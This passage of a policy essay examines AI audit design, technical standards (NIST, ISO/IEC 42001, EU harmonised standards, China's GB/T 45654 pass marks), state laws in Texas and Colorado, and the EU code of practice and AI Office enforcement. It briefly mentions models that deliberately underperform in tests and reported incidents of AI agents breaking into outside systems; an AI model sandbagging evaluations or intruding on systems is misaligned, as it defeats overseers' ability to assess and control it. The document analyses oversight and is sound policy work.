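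Random assignment is harder because so few organisations can do the work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. These groups also specialise, Apollo mainly in testing for deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so drawing from a single pool could send the wrong experts. A regulator could still assign auditors at random within each speciality. With only two or three candidates the result would be easy to guess, but the developer could not pick the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies.

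Somebody would also have to make the developer cooperate with an auditor it had not chosen. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inside of a model, and usually had a few weeks at most. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

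Re-checks may be the feature of the Gujarat experiment most worth copying. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a non-profit body, modelled on the one that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal, could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute could perhaps do the re-checks, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first auditor tested, including its safeguards, because companies often change their systems. Even then, the two auditors might disagree in good faith, since evaluators use different methods and have no agreed threshold for a dangerous ability.

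A 20% re-check rate would also be too low for auditors with few clients. Suppose an auditor slants every report in its client's favor, and each report has a 20% chance of a re-check. The chance that at least one report gets checked is about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵) if it audits 15 factories, but only about 49% (1 − 0.8³) if it audits three AI developers. Because there would be so few AI audits, a regulator could reasonably pay to repeat every important one if it could find enough qualified people.

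Paying auditors for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings provided it, but no one can measure the true chance that an AI model will contribute to a disaster. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator might ask a developer to build a known flaw into a test copy of a model, then pay auditors more if they find it. This would reward skill at finding that kind of flaw, which may not be the kind that matters most.

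None of these changes would make a developer act on an unfavorable report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that reduced their pollution were those most likely to face that penalty. If an AI audit has no legal consequences, a developer could receive an accurate report of a serious danger and release the model anyway.

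## Technical standards that law gives force to

Auditors need criteria to check companies against. In most industries these come from technical standards, which committees of experts write and companies can choose whether to follow. Governments have given AI standards legal weight in three ways. In the European Union, authorities must presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the law. In China, a national standard sets the tests a chatbot must pass before its public release. Two US states passed laws that let companies cite a recognised framework in their defence, though one has since repealed its law.

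### Managing a process and testing a model

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers setting policies and assigning responsibility. *Map* covers working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. *Measure* covers testing for those harms and tracking them. *Manage* covers deciding which risks to deal with first, acting on them and monitoring the system after release. The framework leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept. In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to problems such as invented facts and help with weapons.

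ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, addresses similar topics but sets firm requirements. An organisation must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, report the results to its top managers and correct what went wrong. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

Such a certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not rate its models. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications. Both test for bias before each release, keep records and require a manager's approval. The first company's tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, while the second company's tool rejects both at the same rate. If the first company measured the gap, recorded it and had a manager accept it under company policy, both companies could in principle hold the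 certificate. Testing the tools directly would reveal the difference, provided the testers looked for it.

Checking a company's procedures still has advantages. A test result describes one version of a model on one set of questions, and developers change their models often. A company with good procedures should also catch problems in the next version, or in a use that no test writer expected. But a company can have its paperwork in order and still make a bad product. In Gujarat, the problems with the auditors' reports became clear only when somebody repeated the measurements.

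### Europe's harmonised standards

Since 1985 the EU has left the technical detail of much of its product law to *harmonised standards*. The AI Act does the same for *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

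1. The Commission sends a request to the recognised European standards bodies. For AI it turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A joint committee of the two, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and have no vote.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry. The national members then normally hold a formal vote.
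4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates a presumption of conformity, which means public authorities have to disprove compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The FAQ also says that only harmonised standards offer this benefit, which supports the narrower reading of what the code of practice for general-purpose models offers its signatories.

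The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Each listed standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which duties the presumption covers. If the European Parliament or a member state later objects that a standard falls short, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the listing.

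### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. The AI Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the committee worked for its first year without the law's final text. In 2025 the Commission issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. This would have left companies no time to adopt the standards.

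JTC 21 had to write a new standard for the quality management systems that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. The Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but ruled it unsuitable because its aims and its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is roughly uncertainty about results, whereas in the Act it is the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation can manage the first kind of risk very well and still neglect people outside it.

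In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all of the drafts and criticised their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track, which they called exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but companies will rely on the first version when the rules start to apply, and it could contain errors that commenters had already pointed out.

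The EU then postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as toys and medical devices got an extra year, until 2 August 2028. One aim was to let companies have the standards and guidance before the duties applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the original start date for stand-alone systems.

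The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the readiness of the standards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that legislators dropped this link in favour of fixed dates. That was probably wise, because a company that wanted the rules to start later could otherwise have gained time by prolonging the arguments in the drafting committee. Fixed dates don't fully solve the problem, though, since legislators have now moved them once and companies may hope they will again.

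The first of the new standards, EN 18286, did go through a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it deals with a company's procedures. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet only the quality management duty and must show in other ways that its system is accurate and secure.

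The standards that deal more directly with the systems are further behind. In July 2026 the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still out for public comment, and those on bias and data quality were not expected to reach that stage until September. In February the Commission had said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but it had no plans to do so then.

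In Europe, the voluntary standards were late and delayed the binding requirements, a weakness that the usual case for co-regulation leaves out. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

### China's pass marks

China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, also rely on official standards for practical detail, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public.

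The national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, contains the tests for this assessment. The "T" marks it as recommended, but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that a recommended standard becomes an obligation in practice once regulators refer to it, and says services must meet its pass marks during filing.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full procedure. The translated standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political or illegal content, under the heading of "socialist core values", and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medical information.

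A provider starts with its training data. It samples each source before collecting anything and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters the data, writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and updates them at least monthly. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The main checks are:

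| What the assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
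| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model that refused every question would pass the previous test but fail the last one. The questions that the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't comply by making its model avoid those subjects altogether.

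Sample size affects how much luck matters. With 300 questions, a model has to refuse at least 285 (95%) to pass. A model that would refuse only 93% of such questions in the long run still has about a 10% chance of passing. With 1,000 questions and a 90% pass mark, a model whose true rate is 88% has only about a 3% chance.

Averaging is a more serious problem. For 14 of the 31 risks, including harm to someone's physical or mental health, the 2,000 questions need to include only 20 on each. A sample of 1,000 would therefore contain about ten questions on each of these risks. A model could answer all ten dangerously, lose only one percentage point and still pass. Where a single failure could be very harmful, a separate pass mark for each risk would be much safer.

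Providers may also be able to prepare for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a provider tested the model on the same questions it used to improve it, a high score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. The regulator could avoid this by keeping some test questions secret.

The list of risks also has gaps. Almost all of it concerns the content a model produces. No item specifically covers help with building biological weapons or an AI agent that breaks into a computer system on its own initiative.

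CSET adds that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The standard calls for another assessment after an important update, but the provider does it in-house. Even so, an inspector with access to the model could repeat these tests and compare the resulting number with the provider's, which would not be possible with a general duty to manage risk.

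### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, uses NIST's work to protect companies that look for their own mistakes. It bans building or using AI systems with the intent to do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it.

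A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Following the framework is not enough by itself, because the company must also have found the violation. A company that learns of a violation through its own testing or someone else's report has the same protection even if it doesn't follow the framework.

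Rewarding companies for looking for violations is sensible, since otherwise they may be safer not knowing about them. But the clause doesn't expressly require a company to report or fix the violation it finds. A company can also avoid a suit if the attorney general finds the violation first, because the state has to give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time. The penalty for violations that a company can't fix is between $80,000 and $200,000.

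The defence may rarely come up. Most of the bans depend on intent, which is hard to prove, and a company that intends harm is unlikely to report it internally. The attorney general's special power to demand information about a system also depends on a consumer complaint, and under New York's hiring law, people made few complaints about software they couldn't see.

Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, it also lets a federal agency change what a state defence requires. If NIST weakened the profile, companies in Texas could do less and keep the same protection, even though the Texas legislature had not voted on the change.

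Colorado planned to give NIST's framework a bigger role. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company could demonstrate this care by running a risk management programme consistent with the framework. The state would have judged a company partly by its procedures, so the outcome would have depended on how closely officials examined the results of those procedures.

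The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged it as unconstitutional, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). In May the governor signed a narrower replacement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the provisions that were dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk programmes, yearly impact assessments and legal defences.

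ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that Colorado's new AI law retains duties to inform people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Critics had complained that the original would stifle innovation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

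Companies that adopted NIST's framework to prepare for Colorado's original law have lost the legal benefit there, though the work may still help them in Texas. The framework itself did not change, but a standard that gets its legal force from a statute can quickly lose it when the statute changes.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how Europe writes its AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts worked for, which clients the consultants represented and what happened in the meetings.

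The complaint raises the "democratic deficit" that Hadfield and Clark describe, because the committee settles questions of value as well as engineering. Its members may have to decide how often a system can wrongly reject someone for a loan, or when a person must be able to overrule it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in a letter that the concerns were significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights (published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

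The Commission replied that the committee needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also pointed out that a small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, that trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and that a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. In a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

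This is a fair answer to the claim that big companies outnumber everyone else, but the public can't check it. The questionnaire results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission admits that it has no official figures on whom the experts work for. An "independent" expert could be a consultant to a large AI company. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because a big company can pay someone to attend meetings for years, while the Commission acknowledges that consumer groups and unions struggle with the length and cost of the process. The EU gives the trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards.

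On values, the Commission argues in its defence that elected institutions keep the final say. It reviews each standard before listing it, and Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. These checks should catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are weaker where the Act leaves a question open, for instance by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Several levels could count as appropriate, and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. Others can object to the chosen level during the public enquiry, but under the fast track their objections may have to wait for the next edition.

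Companies influence standards in China as well as in Europe. More than half of the 41 organisations listed as drafters of China's standard are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose own services have to pass the tests. The government presumably settled the political content, so the companies probably had the most influence over the methods and numbers. China's list of drafters is public, whereas Europe offers no equivalent.

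In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision dated 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews their work properly, but encouraged it to press them for more transparency. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public is entitled to see finished harmonised standards, but did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and the Ombudsman cannot order it to release them.

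## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice to turn broad legal duties into detailed instructions more quickly than harmonised standards could. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code in nine months and finished it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way, so signing mostly affects how they prove that they comply.

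### One duty in three documents

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models deal with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The model's provider must notify the Commission, assess the systemic risks and reduce them. The Act does not specify which tests to use or how much risk is acceptable.

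The code of practice's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires every signatory to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.

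The third document is the company's safety framework. It describes the tiers, the safeguards required at each tier and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that reaches a new tier, which gives the regulator some warning.

Suppose a company's framework puts a model in tier 1 for cyberattacks if it can find simple flaws in small programs, and in tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended network without help. The framework allows only vetted customers to use a tier 2 model. If tests put a new model in tier 2 and the company has no system for vetting customers, releasing the model to everyone would break the company's commitment under the code. The company itself chose the vetting rule and the line between the tiers, and neither appears in the Act or the code.

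A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, after allowing a margin for error. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and reassess the risks. This requirement is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic has signed the code, so it still has a similar commitment in Europe, although it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

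The arrangement therefore combines co-regulation with something close to enforced self-regulation, and it has the usual weakness that a company can make its own rules easy to follow. The code limits this by requiring the framework to be "state-of-the-art" and requiring the company to give the regulator an unredacted copy of every update within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. If a company loosened a tier just before its model reached it, officials would see the change and could ask whether the company still met its duty under the Act. METR (2025) has published a template framework that marks which parts come from the code or the Act, so a company has little excuse for accidentally leaving something out.

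### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had worked in industry, academia and policymaking. They revised it over several drafts, taking comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. Companies could therefore argue for weaker wording, but they did not write the text. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the drafters call it the best framework of its kind in the world, though they are assessing their own work.

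The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This probably falls short of a legal presumption of conformity, but signatories still benefit considerably. According to the European Commission's FAQ, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will trust them more because they are open about their methods. In its first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

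A company that doesn't sign the code has to show by other means that it meets its duties. The code is still a reference point for such a company, because the Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code and explains how its measures satisfy the Act. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

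The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that, when the first signatories were announced, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since signatories were expected to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But companies can legally refuse to sign, and some extra scrutiny is reasonable when officials know less about what a company is doing.

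Signatories may also withdraw at any time. A company that found a commitment too expensive could leave the code, but it would still be bound by the legal duty and would have to prove compliance from scratch, probably to a suspicious regulator.

### Assessment before release

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, and lighter tests at set points during the model's development and use. To prevent the weak testing that Anthropic admitted to in 2024, the code requires testers to work at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse it would, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. For most risks, the code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days.

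The company puts the results in a *Model Report* for the AI Office, where it explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report every six months.

The timing weakens this precaution. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The office will therefore often read the report after the public has started using the model. Unlike a nuclear operator, an AI company in the EU needs no licence and can release a model on its own judgement.

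Most of this information also stays confidential, so officials see far more of it than the public does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets.

### Outside evaluation

The code requires both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators to test a model. A company can skip the outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no more capable or dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. Because so few people do this kind of testing, the second exception could apply fairly often.

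The company chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice in the Model Report. The evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but the code doesn't limit the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client. Officials could set a limit in guidance, and the experience of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, suggests that they should.

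After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where one exists, the model's written reasoning. An outsider testing only the public product may be unable to tell whether a dangerous ability is missing or just hidden by a filter. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

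### Incidents and responsibility

Signatories have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities too. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
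| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report has to include the root cause and any safeguards that failed. A company has to report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make lawyers less likely to hold a report back.

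However, the deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. The code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to search for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for customers and others to report them. It also requires signatories to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because logs may no longer exist by the time someone notices an incident.

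The code divides responsibility for systemic risk within a company into four roles. A board committee oversees the whole process of managing the risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be in charge of research or products. An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process works. A company that follows this model is presumed to have met the code's requirement, but it can arrange things differently.

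These roles help with accountability because a named executive has to explain a failure, but companies seem to need help applying them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, found that the roles were the part of the commitment that most needed clarification and offered a detailed checklist.

The code also calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. These are only indicators of such a culture, and they would not clearly protect an employee who spoke to a private evaluator such as METR.

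### What the Commission can do

Companies had to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Before then, it depended on developers to provide access to their models voluntarily. The privacy association IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said officials would make sure they got access after August if they needed it.

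The Commission's powers now increase roughly as follows, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describe:

1. It can request documents and other information from a company.
2. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. If the company offers its own remedy, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
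4. It can have the company restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials may also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

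The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. The fixed limit can be much harsher relative to a company's size. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15% of a year's sales. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company would be more than €9 billion.

The European Commission can get unusually deep access to the models it evaluates. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can therefore order the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive promised to outside evaluators. It can also make a company turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators are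 doing, so that the company can't learn the tests and prepare for them.

The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and prima facie evidence that the company has broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market. This power partly makes up for the lack of a licensing requirement. It would work as a precaution only if officials learned of the danger early enough, and they would often have to learn of it from the company's framework, a whistleblower or an earlier incident.

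Companies have protections too. They get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and they can see the documents behind those findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. They can also object to an outside expert the Commission appoints.

In practice, the European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to use formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. This approach closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and the Commission had its strongest powers from the first day of enforcement.

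### Tips from outside

The AI Office opened three channels for people who suspect a breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about an AI system that the office supervises. People who work with AI companies can use a separate tool to report violations securely. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain about that company through a third channel. These businesses could be especially useful sources, because they use the models heavily and may notice when the documentation is wrong.

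The code's drafters asked for a whistleblower channel in 2025 because they thought existing legal protections were too limited. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and to give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for a response. A channel without these features would be less attractive to people who risk their careers by reporting.

A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the AI Office. It can warn the office about a systemic risk from a model, which allows officials to evaluate that model. It can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

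### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

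The AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready, after a year of being very cooperative. His firm represents AI companies in dealings with the office, so he saw this change from their side.

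Sending questions to so many companies at once was sensible, given Short and Toffel's evidence for watching a company's competitors too. Officials can also compare the answers to find a company whose safeguards are unusually weak, without waiting for an accident.

The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic separately about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies first volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. The office asked them for more details in November and was assessing their replies by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December.

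No fine had followed by then, but four months is too short a time to conclude much. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months, but none led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the early cases still changed companies' behaviour because they showed that officials would use their powers.

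### A small staff

Most critics of the AI Office worry that it has too few people. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a similar size, 36 people, for the unit that evaluates models. McNeil describes another 38 people as a new team, but Soares reports that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

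In 2025 the code's drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act altogether. They praised the office's existing staff but warned that nobody had time to study where AI was heading. They also thought the Commission recruited too slowly and paid too little. The UK's AI Security Institute has no law to enforce, yet it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and offering salaries that were unusually high for government.

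Whether the office has enough staff depends on how many companies it must supervise. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have duties on systemic risk. With 38 safety staff, that is roughly 2.5 to 7.5 people per provider, which is small but not unreasonable. However, the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or let companies show quickly that a model was not among the most advanced. Otherwise, the office could spend its time on models that raise no concern.

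Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is the best short-term approach, and the code helps by making companies organise much of the testing themselves. The office can also appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the past 12 months. Many of the best evaluators work for AI companies, so the office would have few people to appoint if it read this rule strictly, and would allow conflicts of interest if it read it loosely.

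Staff numbers limit enforcement, and political pressure could too. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law in 2026, President Trump warned the EU of "a very big price". Even with enough evidence and experts, the Commission could hesitate to fine an American company.

### Relying on what companies declare

In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and about how much computing power a company used. The computing power figure matters because it determines whether a company has these duties.

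The Act and the code do contain some checks. The Commission can fine a company for supplying false or misleading information. The Model Report must include the results of outside evaluations and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the model's behaviour for themselves.

Five samples can easily miss errors. Suppose the company's testers have wrongly marked 10% of a model's answers as safe. Five random samples have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of including at least one of those answers. If the testers got only 2% wrong, the chance is about 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance of catching a 2% error rate rises to about 64%. The check takes little effort, so officials could use it often, but it relies on the company to choose the samples honestly.

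The Commission's power to test models directly is the stronger answer, because it doesn't depend on the company's records. The letter's signatories agree and urge the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission probably has enough staff to evaluate only a few models thoroughly, but a company that doesn't know whether its model will be next still has a reason to report accurately.

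### Delayed releases

Another objection is that strict rules keep new AI out of Europe. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report on 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

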